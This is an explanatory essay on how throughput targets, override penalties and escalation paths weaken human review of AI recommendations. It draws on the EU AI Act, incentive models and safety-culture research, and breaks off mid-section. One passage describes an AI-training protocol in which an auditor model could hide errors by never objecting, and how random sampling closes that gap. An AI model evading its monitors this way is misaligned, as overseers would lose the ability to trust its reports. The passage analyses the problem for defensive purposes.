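# Whether AI oversight survives operational pressure: incentives, overrides and escalation

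## What oversight requires, and where pressure enters

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means assigning people to check what an AI system does and giving them the power to correct or stop it. Organisations rely on it where an automated recommendation could deprive someone of a job, a benefit or medical treatment, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems the Act classes as high-risk. Researchers, regulators and companies disagree about whether people keep using their power to intervene when cases pile up, deadlines shorten and stopping the system costs money.

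In an ordinary case at a public benefits office, an AI system compares a claimant's file with tax records and recommends stopping his payments. A caseworker has about ten minutes to accept or overrule the recommendation. Her manager receives a weekly count of the files each caseworker has finished, and a file she checked carefully counts the same as one she barely checked.

The caseworker is the reviewer, the person who must check an AI system's output before or after it takes effect. If her manager expects her to finish a set number of files per day, she works under a throughput target. Throughput targets are one form of operational pressure. Other forms are high case volume, short deadlines, cost targets and competition, when these put the organisation or the reviewer at a disadvantage for reviewing carefully.

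Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. It consists of monitoring the system and intervening when necessary. They judge its effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe, so a caseworker's signature on a file does not by itself make oversight effective. They also acknowledge in their definition that oversight has to meet economic as well as regulatory requirements, so cost is part of the problem from the start.

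*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises four conditions that Sterz and colleagues proposed in 2024. The reviewer needs a means of intervening (causal power), enough knowledge to recognise a risk (epistemic access), command of her own conduct, which fatigue can take away (self-control), and the motivation to do the job properly (fitting intentions). *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, uses a slightly different list. It replaces self-control with agency, meaning that the reviewer must be able to override the system when appropriate. The difference matters in a busy office because exhaustion and fear of a manager call for different remedies. Neither list includes time, although a reviewer without it can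 hardly learn what is in the file.

### From output to correction

Pressure can enter before the caseworker opens the file, because whoever designs the system decides what she sees and in what order. The Dutch Data Protection Authority, in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), warns that a label such as "potential fraudster" will influence the reviewer's judgment, and that a system offering only yes or no can rule out a tailored solution she would once have found. (The text was a consultation draft; Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) announced the authority's guidelines that July.) Cost targets can also affect the output. In one of the authority's examples, an intermediary that assesses claims for insurers tells both the algorithm's designers and the human reviewers that decisions should not favour the policyholder too often. The target then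 reaches the reviewer through her instructions and, less visibly, through the algorithm's recommendation.

Time is scarce at the review stage. The Dutch authority does not set a number of minutes, because the right amount depends on the decision, but it holds that less time makes the human contribution less meaningful. It advises organisations to ask whether they impose a daily minimum of cases. Faas and colleagues gave participants with expertise in the subject 20 minutes to check an AI model's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the model's typical mistakes, concentrating on borderline grades, or picking tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. The study was meant to produce ideas for interface design, not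 to measure error rates. Still, a reviewer who is short of time has to choose what to check, and the most enjoyable cases may not be the riskiest.

The European Union report, drawing on a 2017 paper by Cummings about aviation, notes that time pressure can also worsen automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Once a computer has offered an answer, people tend to disregard contrary information or never look for it. Expertise gives limited protection. In a study that the report describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, and experienced readers were susceptible too. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a trial in which 40 clinicians read knee scans and automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. That figure is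 a share of the errors, so it doesn't show how many there were. People can also distrust a system that is more accurate than they are, which the Dutch authority calls algorithmic aversion.

As remedies, the Dutch Data Protection Authority suggests having reviewers reach their own decision before they see the algorithm's, and mixing in random cases that the algorithm did not select. Either measure takes extra time, so an office with a throughput target has a constant reason to drop it. A review reduced to formal approval is rubber-stamping. European data protection law restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and a decision still falls into that category if the human involvement is only a token gesture.

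Suppose the caseworker finds that the system has mistaken a one-off payment for regular income, and she wants to continue the claimant's payments. Acting against the system's output is called an override, and she needs the authority to do it in practice as well as on paper. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Client advisers could formally change the category. But according to the European Union report, they had excessive workloads and no clear guidelines on when to change it, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

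Fear also discourages individual reviewers from overriding the system. If the system turns out to have been right, the override is the reviewer's mistake, whereas it is harder to blame her for agreeing with a wrong recommendation. Much therefore depends on the override policy, which sets who may override, what they must record and what happens to them afterwards. The policy can protect overrides made in good faith, for stated reasons and on the information available at the time, whether or not they prove right. It can also leave reviewers open to discipline, an issue in the dispute over naviHealth, a company that manages care after hospital stays for US health insurers.

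People with the authority to oversee a system can still lose the willingness to do so. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review. The European report attributes this partly to performance targets that prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy.

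If the caseworker suspects that the same misreading affects hundreds of files, overriding one of them is not enough. She has to escalate, which means passing the concern to someone with the authority to change or stop the process. Gaube and colleagues stress that, for this reason, oversight often has to involve several people, with an operator watching single outputs, an expert taking the borderline cases and developers following the system's behaviour over time. But an escalated file stays open and lowers her count for the week, and the manager who receives it may be responsible for meeting the same target. Escalation also fails when the person who receives the concern has no power to act on it. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up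 an external advisory group, but the group could not alter how the regulator applied the algorithm.

The last step is correcting the system itself. In what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, developers look at aggregate results, often over days or weeks, and then retrain or redesign the system. They also describe compliance oversight, in which officers enforce legal and contractual duties. This work is part of institutional oversight, which examines a whole system through testing, audit and approval rather than reviewing single cases. It depends on information from the people who review those cases. If reviewers have no time to record why they overrode an output, developers learn little from the override, and if reviewers have stopped overriding at all, the system will look more accurate than it is. A lack of training can also prevent correction. The Dutch authority describes a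 manager who sees at once that a monitoring algorithm has flagged the wrong employee but has never been shown how to change the entry.

### Many small decisions and a few large ones

The benefits office makes thousands of decisions about individual people, while a company that develops AI models makes a handful of far larger ones about whether to train a more capable model, release it, or pause. Roughly the same steps apply at the AI company. Test results take the place of the recommendation, safety staff or a board committee act as reviewers, and the closest equivalent to an override is a decision to delay or stop a launch that the rest of the company wants.

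Findings about hurried caseworkers are only indirect evidence about AI developers, who face different pressures and have less chance to undo mistakes. Case volume hardly matters at a developer, but launch dates and competitors matter a great deal, and a single objection can cost more than all the errors a caseworker makes in a career. A claimant can appeal and get their payments back, whereas a developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

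### What Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act ask

The AI Act divides duties between providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, and deployers, who use it. Article 14 is mainly about design. Under the text as amended in July 2026, published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to decide not to use the system in a given situation, to "disregard, override or reverse the output", and to halt the system with a stop button or similar means. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Law enforcement, migration, border control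 and asylum authorities are exempt from this rule where the law considers it disproportionate.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". They must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. Together, the two articles cover overriding, escalating and stopping.

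Neither article sets a maximum caseload or a minimum time per case. Neither regulates how employers pay reviewers or whether they may discipline a reviewer who overrides too often. Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities when carrying out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. The benefits office could train its caseworker, give her written authority and an override button, and still count her files every week.

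The Act's wording could be read to mean that reviewers lack authority if they are afraid to use it, and that "necessary support" includes time, but a regulator or a court would have to adopt that reading. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, points out that Article 14 is hard to check in practice because it requires a capability and outsiders can observe only procedure, such as whether someone received training. The Commission could be more specific in the guidelines that the amended Act directs it to issue on applying both articles. Article 26 also leaves other legal duties in place, which may include laws that protect reviewers.

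As of December 2026, neither article applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, on the ground that technical standards and national authorities were late. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems under Annex III, which lists sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to systems under Annex I, which covers AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. The Annex III uses named by the European Commission include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, migration, asylum and border control. The Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same two dates.

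A high-risk system already on the market or in service before the relevant date is exempt from these rules unless its design changes significantly afterwards. A private employer could therefore keep using an unaltered 2026 hiring tool indefinitely without having to meet Article 26's obligations to its reviewers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are unchanged. Developers' decisions to train or release general-purpose models fall under a separate chapter of the Act, which has applied since August 2025.

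### Four views and four disputed points

There are broadly four views on what keeps oversight working under pressure. Some people argue that reviewers will use their power only where doing the job well also serves their own interest, a condition called incentive compatibility. Others rely on culture and protected dissent. They favour a just culture, which protects honest error and reporting but still punishes recklessness, and stop-work authority, a worker's right to halt an operation on safety grounds without prior approval. A third group is sceptical of case-by-case human review and would narrow it, putting the effort into institutional oversight. A fourth holds that only outside enforcement lasts, because an organisation under pressure will eventually loosen the rules it polices itself.

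These views differ on four factual questions. How much worse does a reviewer's judgment get when she has to work faster? What happens to oversight when reviewers are penalized for overriding the system? Do overrides improve decisions, given that people also overrule systems that were right? Do AI developers follow their own safety processes when doing so would lose them money or a lead over a competitor?

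## The view that incentives decide

Economists who study organisations expect people to respond to what their employer measures, rewards and punishes, whatever the written policy says. Within a few weeks, the caseworker at the benefits office will learn that her manager notices finished files and mistaken overrides far more than mistaken approvals. Even if she is neither lazy nor cynical, she may start approving files she doubts, because approval is the sensible choice given the consequences for her. On this view, training courses and reminders to be careful will have little lasting effect because they don't change those consequences.

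Incentives can affect how closely she examines a file and also what she does once she suspects an error. Economists have modelled both.

### Rewarding speed when judgment is hard to measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. It begins with a dispute over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills on the tests. In 1989 a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave her students answers to the statewide tests to improve her own performance rating.

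In a version of the model adapted to the benefits office, the caseworker divides her attention between speed (s) and judgment (j). The personal cost of the work, C(s + j), depends only on the total, so any attention she gives to one comes at the expense of the other. Her employer observes a noisy measure of speed, such as files finished per week, and pays her a fixed wage plus α for each unit of measured output. She therefore chooses s and j to maximise

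wage + α × (expected measured output from s) − C(s + j).

In this expression, careful judgment can only lower her payoff. If α is above zero, she does best by setting j to zero and putting all her attention into speed.

If α is zero, the employee still works. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people take some pleasure in work up to a limit, and that an employee on a fixed wage will work up to that limit and divide her attention as her employer asks. From this they prove that when the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract of this type pays a fixed wage with no reward for measured output. The result holds even if the employee doesn't mind risk.

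The result is so stark because the model treats speed and judgment as perfect substitutes. In a more general version, rewarding one task draws only some effort away from the other, and if doing one task makes the other easier, rewarding the first can help both. For example, a reviewer who sees many similar files might become both faster and more perceptive. We need evidence, such as the studies of patent examiners and loan officers, to know how much speed reduces the quality of judgment. Still, the model explains why an office can sincerely ask for careful review and not get it. The reward need not be a bonus, since a place in a weekly ranking or a lower risk of dismissal would have the same effect as α.

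An employer can encourage a neglected task by rewarding it or by weakening the rewards for whatever competes with it. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that piece rates (pay per item produced) are fairly rare in manufacturing, and that firms using them often monitor quality closely. They also recommend giving easily measured tasks to one employee and hard-to-measure tasks to another, so that only the first works under strong incentives. A benefits office could have a clerk assemble documents under a target and a reviewer on a fixed salary decide the contested files. But Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that speed and quality may be impossible to separate within a single task, because a worker can always hurry at the expense of detail, and this seems to be true of deciding a file.

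### Paying people to check

More accurate AI can make careful human review more expensive. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) describes a setting in which the final decision is wrong only if the AI makes an error and the human reviewer misses it. According to the paper, Bastani and Cachon (2025) showed that, under certain payment schemes, the cost of keeping reviewers attentive can grow rapidly as the AI improves.

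A simple bonus for each correct final decision shows why. If the system is wrong in one file out of ten, careful checking can change the result in at most a tenth of files. If it is wrong in one file out of a thousand, the same care earns the reviewer a hundredth as much, and the office would have to pay a bonus a hundred times larger to make it equally worthwhile. The rare errors may still be serious, but the reviewer gains nothing from checking nearly all the files.

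Effort alone can make it rational to defer to a less accurate machine. In the model in *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025), a person accepts the AI's answer whenever the AI's chance of being right is at least her own minus a discount. The discount is the effort of working out the answer herself, divided by the sum of the reward for being right and the penalty for being wrong. If the effort is 1 and the reward and penalty add up to 10, the discount is 0.1. Someone who would be right 88 per cent of the time will then accept the answer of a system that is right 80 per cent of the time, even if she knows both figures exactly.

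The obvious remedy is to pay people for thinking independently. Holstein and colleagues tested this on 180 online participants, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images with advice from an AI model. One group earned 6p per correct answer. A second earned 3p per correct answer, plus another 3p if they had chosen to solve the image themselves. A third earned 3p per correct answer, plus another 6p if they had solved the image themselves and the AI's confidence was low.

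Both bonuses made participants much less likely to accept the AI's suggestion without attempting the image. The group without a bonus did this about 51 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for the group with the flat bonus and 20 per cent for the group with the targeted one. Accuracy barely changed, at 64.3 per cent without a bonus, 63.2 per cent with the flat bonus and 65.3 per cent with the targeted one. The targeted bonus helped most on images that people tend to classify better than the AI, where accuracy rose from 49.9 to 57.3 per cent. But participants with the targeted bonus completed fewer images in the five minutes, about 24 on average compared with 25 in the group without a bonus.

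Many participants seem to have gamed the flat bonus. In 45 per cent of cases they chose to solve the image themselves and then submitted the AI's answer, compared with 17 per cent in the group that had no bonus to gain. Some of those matching answers must have been honest agreement, though several participants wrote that they chose to "solve" images mainly for the money. Only pennies were at stake and nobody risked a job, but the experiment supports the economists' claim that incentives change how people use AI. It also suggests that if employers reward staff for visibly working independently, staff may only pretend to do so.

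### When departing from the machine makes an error worse

Now suppose the caseworker has studied the file and suspects a mistake. McLaughlin and Spiess have modelled recommendations that act as a default as well as information, so that an error is worse for the decision-maker if she made it by departing from the recommendation.

Their model applies to a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Detention is the safe choice and release is the risky one. If the judge detains someone who would have returned to court and stayed out of trouble, the loss is *a*. If she releases someone who absconds or commits a crime, the loss is *b*. The judge and the designer of the algorithm agree on the values of *a* and *b*. The judge and the algorithm each have information the other lacks, because the judge has seen the defendant and the algorithm has its data. She minimises the expected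 loss by releasing the defendant whenever she puts the probability of a bad outcome at or below *a*/(*a* + *b*). If the two losses are equal, that threshold is 0.5.

The model then adds a personal penalty, Δ, which the judge bears only if the algorithm recommended detention, she released the defendant anyway, and the outcome was bad. Her threshold for release falls to *a*/(*a* + *b* + Δ). If *a* = *b* = 1 and Δ = 2, it falls from 50 to 25 per cent. She now detains a defendant whose risk she puts at 40 per cent, although release is the better decision by her own estimate and the values of *a* and *b* she shares with the designer. Her estimate already takes into account the information in the recommendation, so her caution comes entirely from the penalty.

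The extra penalty can come from institutions. A doctor who harms a patient is easier to sue if she departed from accepted practice. A manager can more easily explain a bad hire if the screening software approved the candidate. Scrutiny is also uneven, because nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. McLaughlin and Spiess show that the same pattern can arise from loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. If the judge treats the recommendation as her reference point and gives losses relative to it double weight, Δ equals the ordinary penalty for the error. A reviewer might therefore defer too much even in an office that has never disciplined anyone.

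The decision-maker follows the recommendation more often when the extra penalty for errors made against it is larger. As the penalty grows without limit, those errors disappear, because she departs from the recommendation only when she is certain. Her decisions get worse on average because she stops acting on information that only she has. Most of the damage is in uncertain cases, since the penalty has no effect on her when she is sure of the answer. McLaughlin and Spiess also prove that in some settings any recommendation of this kind leads to worse decisions than no recommendation.

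They consider a variant in which every departure from the recommendation carries a fixed penalty, whether or not it proves right. The decision-maker may then follow a recommendation she knows to be wrong. They find this variant less realistic in general but think it describes organisations that impose such a penalty deliberately. Requiring a long form for every override would have the same effect.

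One of their assumptions, that the reviewer and the designer agree on how bad each error is, favours the reviewer. If her priorities differ, for example because she is much harsher than the law intends, pressure to follow the algorithm could improve her decisions even though it wastes some of what she knows. This is probably the best defence a manager has for discouraging overrides, but the manager would have to show that the reviewers' priorities are worse than those built into the system.

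The main lesson for designers is that the best recommendation generally differs from the decision the algorithm would make on its own. If people are too afraid to depart from "detain", the algorithm should recommend detention less often. It should also have a neutral answer, such as "don't know", for cases where the person is likely to know better. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, if the neutral answer carries no extra penalty, a designer can always find a three-way rule under which joint decisions are on average at least as good as those of the person or the machine alone. When the algorithm gives a risk score, the designer can get a similar benefit by withholding scores in the middle of the range, even though this leaves the decision-maker with less information.

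But files without a recommendation take longer to decide, so a manager with a throughput target has a reason to ask the supplier for fewer of them.

Professional tennis offers evidence that people shift towards the error that causes them less trouble. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, studied the introduction of Hawk-Eye, a camera review system, from 2006. Officials first call the ball in or out. A player can then challenge the call, and a screen shows where the system judged that the ball landed. If the officials wrongly called the ball in, the reversal normally settles the point. If they wrongly called it out, their call has already stopped play, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, which can start another argument.

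Hawk-Eye had recorded ball positions at some tournaments before players could challenge calls, so the researchers could compare 109 earlier matches with 589 later ones. Under review, officials called more close balls in. For balls landing up to 20 millimetres outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points. For balls up to 20 millimetres inside it, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. Tournaments did not adopt the review system at random, and the estimates are less precise when the researchers compare only events observed both before and after. But officials also adjusted within matches, shifting their close calls away from the type of error that had just been publicly overturned.

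The officials' training, certification and grading did not change, and their evaluations excluded Hawk-Eye results for the first couple of years, so the prospect of a public dispute was apparently enough to change their behavior. Almog and colleagues also looked for signs that officials became careless once a machine could correct them, and found none. The comparison with AI oversight is loose, since in tennis the machine reviews the person. Bail decisions in Kentucky are a closer case. Almog and colleagues cite Albright's work on them as a sign that recommendations give judges "reputational cover".

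### How sure a reviewer has to be

A simple formula combines these pressures. Let p be the reviewer's estimate of the probability that the output is wrong. Let c be the harm to the reviewer from a mistaken override, d the harm to the reviewer from following a wrong output, and k the time and paperwork that any override takes.

If she overrides, she pays k for certain, and she pays c if the output was right after all. Her expected cost is k + (1 − p)c. If she follows the output, her expected cost is pd. Overriding is the cheaper choice for her when

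p > (c + k)/(c + d).

If the two mistakes are equally bad for her and overriding takes no time (c = d = 1, k = 0), the threshold is 0.5, and she overrides whenever she thinks the output is more likely wrong than right. If following a wrong output is only a fifth as bad for her as a mistaken override, and the paperwork is a tenth as bad (c = 1, d = 0.2, k = 0.1), the threshold rises to about 0.92, so a caseworker who is 90 per cent sure that the system has misread a claimant's income will still let it stop his payments.

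Once k is at least as large as d, nobody overrides. Even a reviewer who is certain that the output is wrong would lose k by correcting it and at most k by leaving it alone. If wrong approvals have few consequences for the reviewer, a tedious form can therefore stop overrides even in an office that punishes no one for overriding.

Removing every cost of overriding causes the opposite problem. If c and k are both zero, the threshold is also zero, and reviewers would override at the slightest doubt. They would then throw out many correct outputs, and the office would lose whatever accuracy the system had added.

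The right threshold depends on the harm each mistake does to everyone concerned. Suppose that wrongly stopping a claimant's payments does four times as much harm as wrongly continuing them. Ignoring the reviewer's time, the office should want her to override whenever p is above 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, so even the balanced threshold of 0.5 would be too high. Incentive compatibility here means setting c, d and k so that her personal threshold is close to the one that serves the public.

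### Four override policies compared

The numbers in this table are illustrative, but the differences between the rows follow from what each policy does to the reviewer's costs.

| Override policy | c | d | k | Overrides when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.92 |
| Allowed with a written reason | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| Protected if in good faith | 0 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
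| Protected, with samples of overrides and agreements reviewed | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.28 |

Under the first policy, an override that proves wrong counts against the reviewer, so c is high. Some employers might instead limit the share of outputs a reviewer may override. This limit penalises correct overrides as well as mistaken ones, so the penalty belongs in k. It does more damage there because the reviewer can't avoid it by being right.

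Allowing overrides with a written reason halves the penalty for a mistake in the table but hardly changes the threshold, because writing the reason takes time and the penalty for approving a wrong output is still small. If k rose from 0.15 to 0.2, overriding would stop. Written reasons are still useful, because without them nobody can later decide whether an override was made in good faith. But the office should keep the form short and count the time spent on it as work.

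Good-faith protection reduces c to zero for overrides with a stated and reasonable basis. The formula then becomes k/d, the burden of the override paperwork divided by the personal consequences of approving an error. Neither quantity has anything to do with the claimant. With the numbers in the table, the caseworker still overrides only if she is more than 75 per cent sure of an error. If the office cut k to 0.02, she would override at anything above 10 per cent. Good-faith protection can therefore produce too few overrides or too many, depending on how much paperwork an override requires.

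The fourth policy also changes d. A second reviewer re-examines a random share of the files in which the caseworker agreed with the system and a share of those in which she overrode it. The second reviewer may catch careless agreement, which raises d, and may also catch a careless override, which keeps c slightly above zero. In the table the threshold falls to 0.28, fairly close to the 0.2 that the office should want. If the office sampled only the overrides, it would raise c and leave d unchanged, which would push caseworkers back towards approving everything.

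*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) proposes a way to train AI systems that relies on the same idea. One model answers questions and an auditor flags the answers it believes to be wrong. Every flagged answer goes to a more expensive judge, and so does each unflagged answer with some fixed probability, so an auditor can't hide errors by never objecting. The protocol measures answers by the judge's verdict, which can differ from the truth. An office that uses a second reviewer has the same problem. If she sees the system's recommendation and has her own throughput target, she too may approve it without checking.

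Re-examining a small sample of files can expose habitual rubber-stamping, though it will probably miss a single lapse. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, consider an auditor who inspects 8 of an organisation's 20 controls and spots a fault in an inspected control 80 per cent of the time. The chance of catching a particular fault is 32 per cent in one audit and about 69 per cent over three. They conclude that a better detection rate or a better-chosen sample helps more than extra auditors. By the same reasoning, an office that re-examines a tenth of agreements and notices 80 per cent of the errors in them has only an 8 per cent chance of catching any one wrong approval, but about an 81 per cent chance of catching at least one in twenty wrong approvals.

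The fourth policy is also the only one that gives the reviewer a new reason to look for errors. The formula takes p as given, but a caseworker who has barely opened the file can estimate p only from the system's general error rate. If that rate is 5 per cent, she approves the file under all four policies. Lowering c or k doesn't help her find an error she hasn't noticed. Raising d makes looking for errors worthwhile, though re-examining files takes staff time.

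### Professional ethics and identity

Many reviewers are nurses, doctors, social workers or judges, whose professions have their own standards. Some will override a harmful recommendation even when doing so does them real harm, because they could not otherwise think of themselves as good at their work. Describing them as balancing c against d seems to leave out why they chose the job.

Economists can reply that their models already allow for this. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers will teach some higher-level thinking without extra pay, and their case for fixed wages depends on people doing worthwhile work even when it isn't rewarded. *Job Design and Incentives* (Balmaceda, 2011) explicitly includes moral standards in a model in which firms narrow people's jobs so that they don't neglect poorly rewarded tasks. Firms have less need to do this when workers hold such standards.

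In the override formula, conscience raises d, because following a wrong output now troubles the reviewer as well as exposing her to complaints. If guilt adds 0.5 to d in the penalised office, her threshold falls from 0.92 to about 0.65. This is a large improvement, but she still approves some outputs that she thinks are probably wrong. She also finishes fewer files than colleagues who approve everything. If the office promotes people by their weekly count, and the slowest reviewers leave or lose their jobs, the average level of conscience among those who remain will fall even if nobody's values change.

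Conscience may also not help when a reviewer has no time to read the file, because the reviewer may never learn that there is anything to feel guilty about. Professional pride does not always favour good oversight either. Almog and colleagues cite experiments in which people disregarded AI recommendations because they worried about how others saw them, even though no money was at stake. Working with AI may also weaken the motives that the objection relies on. Holstein and colleagues cite a study by Wu and colleagues in which working with AI often improved people's performance but could also undermine their intrinsic motivation.

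A weakness of this reply is that if guilt, pride and fear of embarrassment all count as incentives, an economist can explain any behaviour afterwards by choosing suitable values for c and d. The claim that incentives decide is testable only if it means that the consequences an employer controls, such as pay, ratings, discipline and paperwork, usually outweigh the ones it doesn't. It would be doubtful if an employer began to penalise overrides and the same staff, using the same system, went on overriding about as often as before.

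## The view that culture and protected dissent can hold

Some organisations work fast with dangerous equipment and still have very few serious accidents. Safety researchers who study them tend to credit shared habits: people report trouble early, junior staff may stop the work, and managers accept unnecessary stops as normal. On this view, the caseworker would keep overriding doubtful recommendations in a busy week if her managers treated overrides as part of the job and nobody had ever suffered for one.

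This view is closer to the economists' position than it first appears, because a promise not to punish mistaken stops is itself an incentive and lowers c in the override formula. Safety researchers add that staff judge such a promise by what happened to the last person who relied on it. The researchers also consider what happens to a concern after someone raises it, which the formula leaves out.

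### High-reliability organisations

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied air traffic control, a large electricity grid and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. Their paper *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) describes a carrier's flight deck, where crews launch and land aircraft in quick succession in a cramped space. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has the authority, and the duty, to suspend flight operations without asking a superior. Officers may criticise his judgment later, but they do not penalise him for being wrong.

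La Porte and Paula Consolini, in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), explain how such organisations cope with pressure. In quiet periods they run by rank and procedure. When work speeds up, decisions move to whoever knows most about the problem, even if that person is junior. In an emergency, people switch to roles they have rehearsed. In a benefits office with a throughput target, by contrast, a heavier load tends to leave the caseworker less room to use what she knows.

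Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe turned this research into advice for managers in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). They recommend treating small failures as warnings, distrusting simple explanations, watching front-line work closely, preparing to recover from errors and deferring to expertise over rank. In an earlier article with David Obstfeld, they retell the story of a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson who reported losing a tool on deck. Commanders diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The commanders then commended the seaman, although his mistake had caused the disruption.

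The theory has a selection problem. The Berkeley group chose organisations with excellent safety records, so it could not tell whether less safe organisations had the same habits. The navy, public agency and regulated utility it studied also faced little competition, so they could pay for spare staff and constant training, which a company competing with a rival might cut first.

### Where just culture draws the line

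Staff who expect punishment for honest mistakes will hide them, but a complete amnesty would also protect people who are reckless. The psychologist James Reason, in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), offers questions for telling honest mistakes from recklessness. Did the person intend harm? Did she knowingly break a safe procedure, and was that procedure workable? Would a colleague with similar training have done the same in the same situation? This last question is known as the substitution test. If the answer is yes, blaming her achieves little, and managers should look for the cause in the system.

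To apply the test to a mistaken override, an office could show the file to several other caseworkers, with the same information and the same ten minutes. If they would have made the same override, it was an honest error. The test works less well for mistaken approvals. Where everyone rubber-stamps, any colleague would have approved the file, so every reviewer is excused. That result suggests the target is the cause, but it helps only if someone is willing to change the target.

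Sidney Dekker, a former airline pilot who studies accidents, objects in *Just Culture* (2007) that the line between honest error and recklessness is a judgment someone makes, usually in hindsight after a bad outcome, and not a fact an investigator can simply discover. He therefore thinks it matters most who makes that judgment. Protection for good-faith overrides does little for the caseworker if the manager responsible for the weekly count decides whether hers qualifies.

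### Toyota's line-stop cord

Toyota's assembly lines have a cord within reach of each worker. When a worker notices a defect or falls behind, she pulls the cord, which lights up a sign and brings her team leader. The line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of her work area, and stops there unless the leader has solved the problem and cancelled the call.

A single pull of the cord is therefore a minor event. Kazuhiro Mishina's Harvard case study of Toyota's Kentucky plant, *Toyota Motor Manufacturing, U.S.A., Inc.* (1992), reports that an average worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times per shift and that typically one of those pulls stopped the line. Such frequent use makes stopping routine, and a leader who receives several calls an hour has no reason to treat each one as an accusation.

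The history of a car factory in Fremont, California, suggests that workers' willingness to stop the line depends more on the organisation than on the people in it. General Motors closed the plant in 1982 after years of poor quality and high absenteeism. Toyota and General Motors reopened it together in 1984. Most of the first workforce came from the old plant, according to Paul Adler's *Time-and-Motion Regained* (1993). Quality and attendance improved greatly under Toyota's methods, which included the cord that workers pull to stop the line. But the new managers also promised to avoid layoffs, so workers had less reason to fear losing their jobs if they admitted a problem. Because culture and incentives changed together, their effects can't be separated in this case.

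### Edmondson's research on speaking up

Amy Edmondson, of Harvard Business School, studies psychological safety, which she defines as a shared belief that a team is safe for interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a superior. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), she compared drug errors in eight hospital units. She expected the best-led teams to make the fewest errors, but they had the highest recorded rates. An observer who did not know the error figures then visited the units and found that staff discussed mistakes more openly where the recorded rates were high. Edmondson concluded that these units probably reported more of their errors, although she had no independent measure of how many each unit made.

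The same doubt applies to a benefits office's count of overrides, since a low number may reflect fear rather than an accurate system.

Her larger study, *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), used interviews, observation and questionnaires to study 51 teams at a furniture manufacturer. Members of psychologically safe teams asked for help, discussed errors and sought feedback more often, and their teams got higher performance ratings from people who used or observed their work. She later studied 16 hospitals that were learning a difficult new form of heart surgery. *Speaking Up in the Operating Room* (2003) reports that teams adopted it more successfully when the surgeon invited nurses and technicians to speak and played down differences in status.

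These studies are observational, and success can make a team feel safe, just as feeling safe can help a team succeed. They also mainly examine whether a junior person speaks up to a leader in the same room. That leader usually wants the operation to succeed as much as the nurse does, whereas the caseworker's manager may have a target to meet.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its way to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks before and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

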